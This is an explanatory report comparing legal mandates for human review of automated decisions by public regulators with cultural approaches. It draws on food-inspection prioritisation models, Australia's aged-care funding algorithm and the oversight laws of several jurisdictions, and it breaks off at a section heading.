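# Human review and accountability mandates for automated decisions by public regulators, compared with cultural change

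## How regulators automate decisions, and what it means to require a human

A human review mandate is a binding rule that a person must examine certain automated decisions, before or after they take effect. An accountability mandate is a binding duty to answer for the system behind those decisions, for example by naming a responsible official, assessing the system's impact, keeping records, publishing details or submitting to an audit. Legislatures have imposed both on public agencies, which use software to choose whom to inspect, sort applications, set entitlements and propose penalties. People who doubt that such rules work disagree about what should replace them. Some favour institutional oversight, which controls whether and how an agency uses a system. Others would start with agency culture, the shared habits, incentives and expectations that govern how staff act when nobody is enforcing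 a rule.

A regulator here is a public body that licenses, inspects, supervises or penalises people and firms, such as a food inspectorate or a securities commission. "Public agency" is a broader term that also includes welfare and tax offices. An automated decision is one that software makes or largely shapes, whether the software applies fixed rules or a statistical model fitted to past cases.

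### A food business, from selection to appeal

When a café registers with its local council in England, it joins a backlog of businesses awaiting inspection, which grew steadily after the pandemic began. Council officers have long decided by hand which businesses to visit first, based on the type of food, the customers (a care home ranks high) and the operator's history. Each council does this differently.

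The Food Standards Agency, the food regulator for England, Wales and Northern Ireland, built a model to help prioritise businesses for inspection. Its *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme*, a public record of the tool, describes about 120 data descriptors, from business type and opening hours to census data on the neighbourhood. The model uses these to predict the hygiene rating, from 0 to 5, that a business would get at its first inspection, and the probability that it complies with the rules. Officers see the predictions as a list or a map and combine them with what they know of the area. Councils began testing the tool in April 2022, but the agency decided against live use for "multiple reasons and competing priorities", according to its June 2023 case study, *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses*.

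In 2015, Chicago's health department began using a model to schedule inspections of more than 15,000 food establishments by their predicted likelihood of a critical violation (Kannan, 2019, *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*). The model changed the order of inspections but not their frequency. In a simulation on test data, following the model's order found restaurants with critical violations seven days earlier on average, and 69% of them in the first half of the inspections.

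Risk scoring produces this order, and the factors in a score are not always facts about the business. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2021) reproduces the Chicago model's weights. The largest are for groups of inspectors, at 1.555 for one group and −1.306 for another, compared with 0.427 for a serious violation at the last visit. All of these are yes-or-no variables, so their weights can be compared directly. The forecast depended more on who would carry out the inspection than on the restaurant's record. An officer who sees only the final ranking cannot notice this. Explainability means being able to say why a system gave a particular output, in terms its audience can use. Here it would have meant telling a restaurant owner that her early visit was due in good part to the inspector's reputation for strictness.

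An officer then inspects the kitchen and, in the British scheme, scores food handling, the condition of the premises and the quality of management, according to HygieneScout, a site that republishes the ratings. Neither the British nor the Chicago tool decides whether a business has breached the rules, though either could influence the officer who does. The Food Standards Agency listed among its risks that seeing a predicted rating may influence an officer's inspection. Human inspections are also an imperfect standard for judging software. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* features the work of Harvard researchers Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel, who found that the number of violations an inspector cites falls by 3.2% with each further inspection in a day. A model trained on inspection records also reproduces the effects of inspectors' tiredness.

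At the penalty stage, software could propose or issue a sanction. The two food tools stop well short of that, but some legislatures let other regulators go further. A late 2023 article from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD) lists several federal statutes that let an official arrange for a computer program to make decisions. At least one of these statutes treats the program's decision as the official's own.

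In the last step, the café can appeal its rating by the ordinary route. The Food Standards Agency left this route unchanged because it reasoned that a tool for setting priorities should not affect how an officer assesses the premises. That is sensible, but the café cannot appeal against having been picked early, and a filthy restaurant that the model ranked near the bottom has no reason to complain. The effect of requiring a human therefore depends heavily on the decision point, the step at which the law requires a person to act. A rule that an official must confirm every penalty does not cover the choice of whom to inspect.

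### What regulators use software for

Most of the documented tools help regulators choose what to inspect or investigate. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) surveys American practice for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. It takes enforcement to cover detecting, investigating and prosecuting breaches of the laws an agency administers. The Securities and Exchange Commission has one tool that learns from past misconduct to pick out suspicious company filings, and another that looks for insider trading by comparing the behaviour of traders who profited with that of traders who lost money. The Department of Agriculture has piloted a program for finding invasive pests at ports of entry. The Environmental Protection Agency ran a proof-of-concept trial with the University of Chicago to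 target inspections at facilities that handle hazardous waste, which improved the detection of violations by 47% according to the agency's own inventory of its AI projects. As Karanicolas describes them, all these tools help staff decide where to look, and none of them imposes a penalty.

Environmental and public-health regulators can also use software earlier, to decide what to regulate. The Knight Institute's *Is the Administrative State Ready for Big Data?* gives the examples of predicting an untested chemical's toxicity from that of related chemicals, mapping pollution hot spots, and searching manufacturers' reports of adverse effects for products that need urgent attention.

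It is hard to say how often regulators automate decisions. Karanicolas cites three counts for the American federal government: 157 uses of AI across 64 agencies in a 2020 report, more than 1,200 current and planned uses in a later survey by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, and over 700 in an official database in September 2024. These counts are not a reliable guide to the trend, because the GAO figure includes planned uses and one of the two heaviest users in that survey was NASA, which is not a regulator.

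The data on financial supervisors, the regulators of banks and markets, are better and newer. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 130 central banks and other financial regulators. About 48% were still exploring AI or had not engaged with it, 33% were running pilots and 18% were scaling up. Market surveillance was the most common supervisory use, with 31% piloting or deploying it, ahead of anti-money-laundering supervision at 27% and consumer protection at 25%. And 63% found it difficult to measure AI's value to them.

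Central Banking's *Supervisors report sharp increase in AI adoption* gives a much more optimistic picture. In that 2026 benchmark, only 25.7% of institutions reported no AI use, whereas a year earlier only 24.2% had reported any. The sample had 35 institutions, so a few different respondents could account for a fair part of the jump. The benchmark also counts any use, however minor. *Starting with the basics* (2025), a stocktake from the Bank for International Settlements, found that most of the generative AI tools supervisors had in use did basic document processing. Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026) cites a Cambridge SupTech Lab figure that 85% of financial authorities in advanced economies use some form of supervisory technology, a label that covers far more than AI. The same lab's report, as cited by S&P Global, puts widespread use of generative AI at 2%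 of supervisory authorities. These figures are compatible because many supervisors have some tool in use, but few have rebuilt their work around one.

The typical automated step in a regulator's work produces a flag, a ranking or a summary. It comes early in the process, and a lawyer might hesitate to call it a decision.

### In, on and over the loop

A solely automated decision is one in which no person has a real influence on the outcome. By this definition, a decision is still solely automated if a clerk rubber-stamps the software's output, approving it without examining it.

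Engineers and lawyers use terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely to describe a person's role in automated decisions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a causal test to distinguish them. With a human in the loop, the system issues no decision until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system issues decisions by default, and a person who monitors it can stop or change them. For example, one notice of a fine might wait until an officer signs it, while another goes out on Friday unless an officer blocks it. If the officer is ill that week, the first business receives no notice and the second is fined, even though the two arrangements may look nearly alike on an organisation chart and are only one level apart on an older engineering scale of automation.

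A person on the loop may watch in real time or audit the week's output afterwards, in which case she can correct only future decisions. Baum and Laux add a third arrangement, which they call anticipatory. Before the system runs, people set limits on what it may do, then revise those limits based on the results. Some writers speak of a human over the loop, a phrase with no settled meaning that here refers to the anticipatory arrangement. For example, a council would have people over the loop if it let a model order visits to cafés but never to care homes, and reconsidered that rule every quarter.

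Baum and Laux therefore argue that a compulsory sign-off can put a person in the loop without providing any oversight, and that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it with an experiment. They also concede that the label depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process, and the British food tool illustrates this. The Food Standards Agency called its approach "human-in-the-loop" because an officer checks the predicted rating before any decision. That is accurate for the café at the top of the list, but the café in nine-hundredth place can remain unvisited without anyone doing anything, so for that outcome the officer is on the loop at best.

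For human review to be meaningful, the reviewer needs the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. The British tool appeared to fall short on competence, because the agency provided a user guide but no training. An agency can also make it easy or awkward for reviewers to override the software's recommendations. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Analytics with a Side of Discretion* argues for a middle course in health inspections, "documented exceptions", in which staff may depart from the analysis but must leave a record.

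Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice even when available evidence contradicts it. An inspector who has read "predicted rating: 5" may let a questionable fridge pass. The Food Standards Agency named this as a risk of its tool, along with the opposite problem of staff distrusting the system and discarding good advice. Requiring a person to take part does not by itself solve either problem.

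### Mandates, guidance and culture

Three instruments can get a competent person involved in a decision, and public debate tends not to distinguish them. The first is a mandate, which is binding. An agency that ignores it acts unlawfully, and somebody may be able to take it to court. The second is guidance, which is only advice. The Food Standards Agency told councils never to set inspection priorities by its predictions alone, but it did so in usage notes for a voluntary tool. Australia relied on advice for years. AICD traces it from a set of best-practice principles in 2004 through an ombudsman's guide in 2007, and cites a 2021 Australian National University audit which concluded that the rules for government AI were "soft" where they should have been "hard". Agencies can decline advice. Karanicolas notes that when the GAO made recommendations on AI to 19 agencies, only 10 fully agreed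 to comply.

A government's assurance of human review can easily be mistaken for a mandate. When Australia's parliament let AUSTRAC, the anti-money-laundering regulator, use computer assistance in 2023, the government said that people would still make discretionary decisions and any decisions likely to harm someone. It put this assurance in the bill's explanatory memorandum and relied on internal business rules to carry it out.

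Culture isn't written down, so it can differ between two councils that have the same model and user guide. At the end of the month, a manager at one council might ask an officer why she skipped the top ten names in the ranking, and listen to her answer, while a manager at the other asks an officer how many visits she fitted in. Within a year, officers at the two councils will probably be treating the ranking quite differently.

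### Three senses of accountability

"Accountability" has at least three meanings in this literature, one of which is giving reasons. American administrative law relies heavily on this meaning, since a court can set aside an agency decision that it finds arbitrary or capricious. The Knight Institute essay treats reason-giving as one of two features that make the decisions of unelected officials legitimate. Staff who cannot explain their own tool's output will struggle to give reasons.

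Requiring a human can also mean naming someone who is accountable for the decisions. The Food Standards Agency's public record lists one of the agency's directors as the senior responsible owner and Cognizant as the contractor that developed the model. The Australian statutes can do something similar through a legal fiction. If the law treats the computer's decision as the secretary's, the secretary is accountable even for cases they never saw.

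The remaining sense is bearing consequences, such as losing in court, paying compensation, withdrawing the system or perhaps losing a post. An agency can satisfy either of the other senses without facing any consequences. It can publish a clear explanation of a bad decision and carry on, or name a director on its website with no sanction attached. Karanicolas describes how an automated system for allocating Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, drastically cut services for housebound patients in Arkansas and Idaho. Their complaints had no effect until civil-liberties and legal-aid lawyers sued.

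### Where the evidence comes from

That case concerns welfare, and most studies of how officials handle automated advice come from welfare offices, child protection and the courts. Even Karanicolas, who writes about enforcement by regulators, takes his main cautionary examples from Medicaid and from software that scores criminal defendants. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Studies inside a regulator are scarce. In *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) worked with Boston's inspections department to compare three ways of choosing restaurants to visit: the inspectors' own judgment, a simple average of past violations, and a random forest, which is a model that combines the predictions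 of many decision trees.

Findings from courts and welfare offices may not apply to regulators, because regulators mostly oversee firms. Many firms can afford lawyers, and some have a commercial motive to learn what the software looks for and avoid it. Karanicolas reports a concern that contractors or staff could sell that knowledge, which gives regulators a reason for secrecy that benefits offices have less often. Data-protection rights generally belong to individuals, not companies, although the distinction is less clear for small traders. The Food Standards Agency found that a number of food businesses operate from private home addresses.

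Regulators' staff also differ from judges. An environmental health officer has technical training and can check a prediction within the hour by inspecting the kitchen, whereas a judge who refuses bail never learns what the defendant would have done if released. Such expertise might make reviewers better or more stubborn, and evidence about judges cannot settle which.

The largest difference between regulators and welfare offices is probably discretion. A welfare office has to decide every claim it receives, and for most claims the law supplies a correct answer that someone can later check the decision against. A regulator chooses whom to pursue, and no statute specifies the right choices. A claimant affected by a benefits error has a decision letter and a reason to complain, whereas a targeting error may leave a factory uninspected without anyone notifying the people who live downstream.

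## The case for requiring human review by law

Danielle Keats Citron, an American law professor, set out much of the case for human review in *Technological Due Process* (2008). State governments had begun to let software refuse or end welfare benefits. Citron argued that the usual protections against a bad official decision, such as notice, a hearing and reasons, stop working when a program decides. In Colorado, programmers had written hundreds of incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, in effect making policy that no legislature or agency had adopted.

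Legal scholars, ombudsmen and human rights commissioners have since taken up the argument and want statutes to guarantee that a qualified person can examine and change certain automated decisions. Most of their examples come from welfare and aged care. Much of their reasoning also applies to a regulator that revokes a licence or imposes a fine, but it applies less well to one that is only choosing whom to inspect.

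### Australia's aged-care assessments

In Australia's aged-care system, a trained assessor carries out every assessment but is not allowed to change the result. Since November 2025, anyone seeking government-funded help at home has had to go through the Integrated Assessment Tool, a structured digital questionnaire. An assessor interviews the person and records their physical, cognitive and social needs. One algorithm converts the answers into one of eight funding levels, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The funding algorithm applies fixed rules, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*. Funding ranges from about A$10,700 a year at the lowest level to A$78,100 at the highest. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* reports that a one-level error changes a person's funding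 by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

Legally, an official called an assessment delegate decides the funding level, but the delegate must follow the criteria and methods in the rules, according to internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The assessor therefore influences the answers entered, but nobody can change the funding level that results from them.

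In its early guidance, the department promised assessors the power to override the tool, but it removed that power before launch, according to Aged Care Guide. It did so against expert advice, Hindustan Times reports, to get consistent results across thousands of people.

Complaints followed quickly. In July 2026, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that some people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened received less support than before. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Providers earn more from larger packages, so they are not neutral, but clinicians also criticised the tool. HelloCare (2026) reports that the Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric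 Medicine called it "unsafe".

iTnews reported that the department had received 834 requests for internal review since November. Aged Care Guide put the number at 989, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the previous system. By early June the department had finalised 606 of these. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. (These outcomes add up to 65 fewer than the total.) Of the decisions it either affirmed or changed, the department changed 59%. An earlier count was much lower. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate committee that 24 of the first 181 finalised reviews had produced a different decision. Neither figure measures the tool's error rate, because people with the most reason to complain are the most likely to ask for a review.

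In June 2026 the government let assessors reopen an assessment and correct the answers, though they still could not change the resulting level. Despite the government's opposition, the Senate then passed a bill to restore the override. Under the bill, the tool must "support, not replace, professional judgement". On the morning of the vote the government announced its own override, but only for "outlier" cases, according to *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, a statement by the Australian Greens, who co-sponsored the bill. In July the bill had not yet passed the lower house.

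The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published his report on 26 October 2026. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and said a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. One of his ten recommendations was a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the department only "noted" this recommendation. It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year. In late November,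 Yesil (2026) reported in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that a Senate committee had also called for an immediate change in the law in an interim report.

### Correcting errors and handling the unforeseen

The most familiar argument for human review is that people catch mistakes. An assessor visiting someone at home can notice things the questionnaire doesn't ask about. The Ombudsman's report includes a complaint from a family whose mother faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*. One complaint cannot show how often this happens, and the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct. But there are reasons to expect errors. The tool combines 11 assessment instruments, each with its own error rate, and Hindustan Times reports that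 the tool's designers relied on experts' estimates of how much support people needed based on their answers. No public evidence shows that anyone checked these estimates against the care people went on to need.

The strength of this argument depends partly on which errors the reviewer may fix. An assessor may have ticked the wrong box, or she may have answered everything correctly and still got an unsuitable level. Australia's June change deals only with wrong answers. It may also tempt an assessor who disagrees with the level to alter her answers until the level changes, which would leave a false record of the person's health and hide the disagreement from anyone trying to improve the tool. An open override with written reasons avoids that problem. The argument still assumes that reviewers will correct more errors than they introduce, which experiments can test.

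The argument from discretion applies even when nobody makes a mistake. Citron relied on the legal distinction between rules and standards. "Cancel the payment if the claimant misses two appointments" is a rule, and a programmer can encode it. "Cancel the payment unless the claimant has a reasonable excuse" contains a standard, because someone has to judge what is reasonable in circumstances the legislature did not list. To encode a standard, a programmer must replace it with a rule, and the agency then applies a rule that nobody voted for. Citron therefore wanted agencies not to automate decisions that call for discretion.

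In *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law*, Sheehy and Ng raise a similar worry about predictive models and question whether governments can or should hand subjective judgements to them.

Software can remove discretion that a legislature has granted. In 2022, Australia's parliament gave officials more discretion over whether to cancel a job seeker's unemployment payment for missing required activities. Nobody added that step to the computer system, which went on cancelling payments automatically. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* describes the Ombudsman's finding that officials did not exercise the discretion either. The error went unnoticed for about 17 months, until outside lawyers advising on a different matter raised it, and the department took almost ten more months to decide to pause cancellations. This supports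 the proponents' view that discretion needs a real step in the process, but it also shows that giving officials discretion by law can have no effect if the software gives them no occasion to use it.

Australia's government has since proposed to automate some discretion openly. A 2026 disability insurance bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, wrote on LinkedIn that the bill would make an automated decision harder to review, according to iTnews.

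This argument is probably stronger for regulators than for benefits offices because regulators have wider discretion. When an environmental regulator responds to a leaking tank, a table of penalties can narrow the choice between a warning, a fine and a prosecution, but its drafters cannot anticipate every circumstance, such as an owner who reported the leak himself.

### Hearings, reasons and responsibility

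Fair procedure matters even when the decision is correct. A person about to lose her livelihood or home help should be able to make her case to someone who could be persuaded by it, and then learn why she won or lost. Citron proposed that software keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain in detail how far they relied on the software.

Giving reasons also makes it possible to challenge a decision. Sheehy and Ng point out that someone who cannot discover why a system decided against her cannot ask a court to review the decision, which undermines the main way administrative law holds governments to account. In the aged-care system, families could appeal but often did not know what the score was based on. The department published information about its classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear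 whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

People also need to know when software was involved in a decision. Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did, according to iTnews. None published a policy on its use of the technology. The group reportedly included the Clean Energy Regulator, so the problem is not confined to welfare.

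Publication and audit trails would supply the missing reasons for decisions, but a person would still need to hear objections. That reviewer could not explain a decision without seeing how the software reached it. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) accordingly treats human oversight, transparency and review as necessary together.

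The argument from responsibility is that an identifiable person should have to answer for a decision that harms someone. The Medical Republic reports in *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* that the aged-care department forbade assessors to correct the tool's results, then blamed them when the results were wrong. Assessors' bad answers can produce bad results, so the department may have been right about some cases, but assessors had no way to prevent wrong results that had other causes.

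A badly drafted mandate could make officers responsible for errors they had no chance to find. This would happen if a statute required an officer to sign every penalty notice, but her manager gave her only thirty seconds for each and the software didn't show its evidence. Proponents therefore argue that whoever answers for a decision must have had the authority and the means to change it.

### Why a statute

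Proponents want a statute because an agency could accept all four of these arguments and still prefer to arrange reviews through its own guidance, which is easy to withdraw. The promised override in the aged-care system lasted only until the department changed its mind. After the Senate vote, the Aged Care Minister, Sam Rae, promised a new form of human oversight that his government would devise itself. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports the opposition's answer that only legislation could guarantee it.

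Money is the other reason. Budgets show reviewers' salaries but not the errors they prevent. Sheehy and Ng describe how management methods borrowed from business have led administrators to focus more on case numbers and targets and less on the effects on vulnerable people. A manager who must cut 5% from the budget will see the review team as an obvious place to cut. If a statute requires the team, she has to cut something else or publicly ask the legislature to repeal the requirement.

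Recommendations have a poor record by comparison. The royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme that miscalculated welfare debts, called for a consistent legal framework for automated decisions with a clear path to review, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The government agreed to consider it, but three years after the commission reported, ministers had got no further than asking the Attorney-General to develop one. The Ombudsman also found that the aged-care department had not complied with two of the commission's recommendations.

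However, the durability that proponents value in a legal mandate also makes a bad one hard to remove, so its wording matters a great deal. Australia's aged-care assessors, for example, lack an override because of binding rules made under an Act of Parliament. Those rules have so far remained in force despite a Senate vote, criticism from the Ombudsman and an open letter from 21 politicians.

### What the human is there to do

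Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) focus on that wording in *Humans in the Loop*. They criticize lawmakers for adding a person to an automated process without considering what that person can do there. They take no side on whether people or software should decide, a question on which they say they cannot agree among themselves.

Crootof and colleagues describe a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after the lists that engineers once drew up of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker sees that software handles unusual cases poorly and people handle them well, so the lawmaker adds a person, expecting the combination to have the strengths of both. But combining them creates new difficulties, such as automation bias or a reviewer who has lost the skill to decide without the software. Crootof and colleagues therefore want the law to regulate the person and the software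 as one system, and to begin by stating which role the person should serve. They distinguish nine roles, which the table illustrates with a regulator that uses software to propose fines.

| Role | What the person is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixing errors, adapting to circumstances, countering bias | Cancels a fine that the software addressed to the wrong company |
| Resilience | Keeping the process safe when the system fails | Stops all notices after a faulty update |
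| Justificatory | Giving reasons that make the decision legitimate | Writes the explanation that goes with the fine |
| Dignitary | Treating the person affected with respect | Meets the owner before deciding |
| Accountability | Carrying legal or moral responsibility | Answers for the fine at a tribunal |
| Stand-in | Representing human values, or showing that someone has taken care | Signs the notice |
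| Friction | Slowing the process down | Holds each notice for two days |
| "Warm body" | Preserving human jobs | Keeps a post that the software could replace |
| Interface | Helping people deal with the system | Explains the online form to a shopkeeper |

These roles need different people and different working conditions. Stopping a faulty system requires technical knowledge and the authority to act immediately, while giving someone a respectful hearing requires patience and several free hours. An officer with a target of sixty files a day will not be able to do either.

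The list also helps clarify the Australian dispute. According to The Medical Republic, a departmental official told the Senate committee that a qualified assessor helps the older person understand what support is available and plan how to use it. That is an interface role, which assessors may well perform conscientiously. But families had learned that a trained clinician would assess them, so it was reasonable for them to expect a corrective role too. If the Act had named the assessors' role, members of parliament would have known before voting that nobody would correct the results.

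### Choosing the decision points

Few proponents want a person to check every output, because staff time is limited and a reviewer who faces thousands of routine files soon stops reading them. Human review is most needed where the arguments above apply most strongly, which suggests four criteria.

One criterion for requiring human review is severity: losing a professional licence warrants review more than receiving a reminder letter does. The second is reversibility. A regulator can refund a wrongful fine with interest, but a restaurant wrongly shut for three months may never reopen. The third is discretion, since a person adds most where the law sets a standard and least where the software only has to check a date. The last is the affected party's ability to appeal. A bank will instruct its lawyers to challenge a bad decision, whereas a frail person living alone may not even open the letter.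 Sheehy and Ng note that the people social programmes are meant to help are often the least able to challenge a mistake.

Easy appeals can justify a lighter check beforehand, because errors will come to light and be fixed. In the aged-care system, appeals were hard to use. Before June, correcting a simple data-entry mistake meant going through a 90-day process, according to HelloCare. In July, the government announced a procedure for assessors to refer wrong results to the department. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports that the Ombudsman doubts this goes far enough. He wants assessors to be able to correct results themselves.

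Under Sheehy and Ng's simpler test for benefits, the "Golden Rule", software may grant a claim on its own, but a human administrator must review every refusal. Reviewers therefore spend their time on the decisions where an error would hurt the claimant. The Senate's bill is similar in that its override, according to Aged Care Insite, applies when the tool has under-identified a person's needs or priority.

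The Golden Rule works less well for regulators, whose approvals can harm third parties. If software wrongly grants a benefit, the treasury loses some money. If it wrongly grants a permit to a chemical plant, neighbours who were not party to the application may suffer. A regulator would therefore need human review of some approvals as well as refusals. The order in which a council inspects cafés would seldom qualify for human review under the same four criteria, since an early visit does the owner little harm and a missed one leaves no single decision for a reviewer to examine.

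### Huq's alternative: a well-calibrated decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq argues against such a right. He says the usual complaints about software, that it is inaccurate, opaque or disrespectful, also apply to many human decisions and do not justify requiring a person to decide. He instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision that includes protections for due process, privacy and equality.

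A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. Suppose a food regulator's model gives 200 restaurants a 30% chance of a serious violation. If inspectors then find serious violations at about 60 of them, the model is calibrated at that level. If they find 120, the model greatly underestimates the risk. An auditor with the complete results would see this immediately, but a reviewer looking at one restaurant at a time would struggle to notice. Huq's proposal seems better than reviewing individual decisions when regulators use a model to choose inspections, since inspectors can later check its predictions.

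Huq's argument is weaker on the points that best support human review. Calibration describes a group, so a perfectly calibrated model can still be wrong about a particular person who has evidence the model never saw. Measuring calibration also requires an outcome to compare with the prediction. Inspectors can record whether they found rats, but no comparable observation shows whether an excuse was reasonable or a penalty was proportionate. Someone also has to do the measuring, and nobody has publicly done it for the aged-care system. Huq's right would have helped older Australians only if it had forced the department to carry out those studies.

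Sheehy and Ng combine human review of refusals with a monitoring body that would continually check the system's calibration. This seems sensible for benefits decisions, because the two measures catch different errors.

### The argument from consistency

In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, and Alicia Lai argue that critics hold software to a standard that officials do not meet. People get tired, have prejudices and disagree with one another, so the fair comparison is with the officials an agency actually employs. Evidence from food regulation supports this premise, since inspectors' findings vary with how tired and how strict they are. The Parliament of Australia's chapter *Automated decision-making* likewise lists greater efficiency, accuracy and consistency among the potential benefits of automation.

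The aged-care department made much the same case, describing standardisation as a way to share its limited funds consistently and equitably. This argument deserves more weight than the department's critics usually give it. If assessors can raise funding levels, the most articulate families and the clients of the most generous assessors will probably do best, and under a fixed budget other people will wait longer.

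Proponents reply that a system can be consistent and still be wrong. According to Hindustan Times, the algorithm may underestimate cognitive and complex needs and set funding systematically lower than experts would. If so, it consistently underfunds people with dementia. The system is also only partly consistent, because human assessors still supply the answers. Two assessors may record the same tremor differently, and the algorithm will then set different funding levels. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications.

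How much an override reduces consistency depends on the threshold for using it. The government's "outlier" test would leave most results unchanged. The Ombudsman's best-interests test is much broader. More funding is in almost any older person's best interests, so a delegate who applied the test literally could raise nearly everyone's funding. A narrower power to correct clinically inappropriate results, with written reasons and regular comparison between assessors, would preserve more consistency. A regulator that sets fines would need an even stricter threshold, because its reviewers will hear mostly from firms that can afford to argue, and each reduction they grant gives one firm an advantage over a competitor that paid in full.

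## How the mandates are written

Lawmakers who want a person involved in automated decisions have mostly used one of three phrases. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government software, and grouped them by central principle. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen call for officials to keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

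The first group consists entirely of passed or proposed legislation, much of it modelled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibit solely automated decisions by default. Brazil and Uganda allow them but protect the people affected. Twelve of the laws let people ask for a human to review a decision afterwards.

Most of the second group concerns American risk-scoring tools for criminal justice and child protection. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a model to help screen reports of child neglect, and emphasises that its supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions". In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court similarly let judges consult risk scores at sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. But officials with this discretion can still accept a score without looking any further.

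A Washington State law from the third group requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions that involve facial recognition. Green found no precise definition of "meaningful" in any of the seven documents, but together they suggest that the reviewer must be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and weigh all relevant information instead of depending on the software's advice.

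Green's survey also shows that the strictest wording is more common in guidance than in legislation. Five of the eight guidance documents call for meaningful input, compared with only two of the 23 pieces of legislation. Green doubts that any of the three approaches works, but differences in wording still determine who gets a review and when.

### The laws and whom they bind

The GDPR binds public authorities as well as companies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A regulator can rarely rely on contract or consent, because it doesn't contract with the traders it licenses, and a trader can hardly feel free to refuse an agency that could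 close her down. The protection a regulator owes under Article 22 therefore depends largely on what national legislatures put in the authorising statute.

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their use, and its strictest duties apply to uses classed as high-risk. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively. Article 26 adds duties for the organisation using the system, which may be a public agency. Bauer (2026) explains in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that these duties were originally due on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as creditworthiness checks and employment decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products.

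Canada's rules come from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments, but it is an internal instruction, not a statute. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers about 97 institutions and any system they have developed, bought or significantly modified since April 2020. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the Privacy Commissioner or other officers who report to parliament. Provinces and cities have their own rules, if they have any.

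The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which bind both public agencies and private companies. Article 22 prohibited solely automated decisions unless an exception applied, whereas the new articles generally allow them if the organisation provides safeguards. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health records.

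American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on rights or safety. Like Canada's directive, it is an instruction from the executive branch to its own agencies, and it does not bind state agencies or private firms.

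Australia has no comparable general law. The framework that the Robodebt royal commission recommended is still a plan, while the disability insurance bill would authorise computers to exercise discretion in one programme. If parliament passes the bill first, officials will have the power to automate judgement before there is a general rule on reviewing the results.

### What triggers the duty

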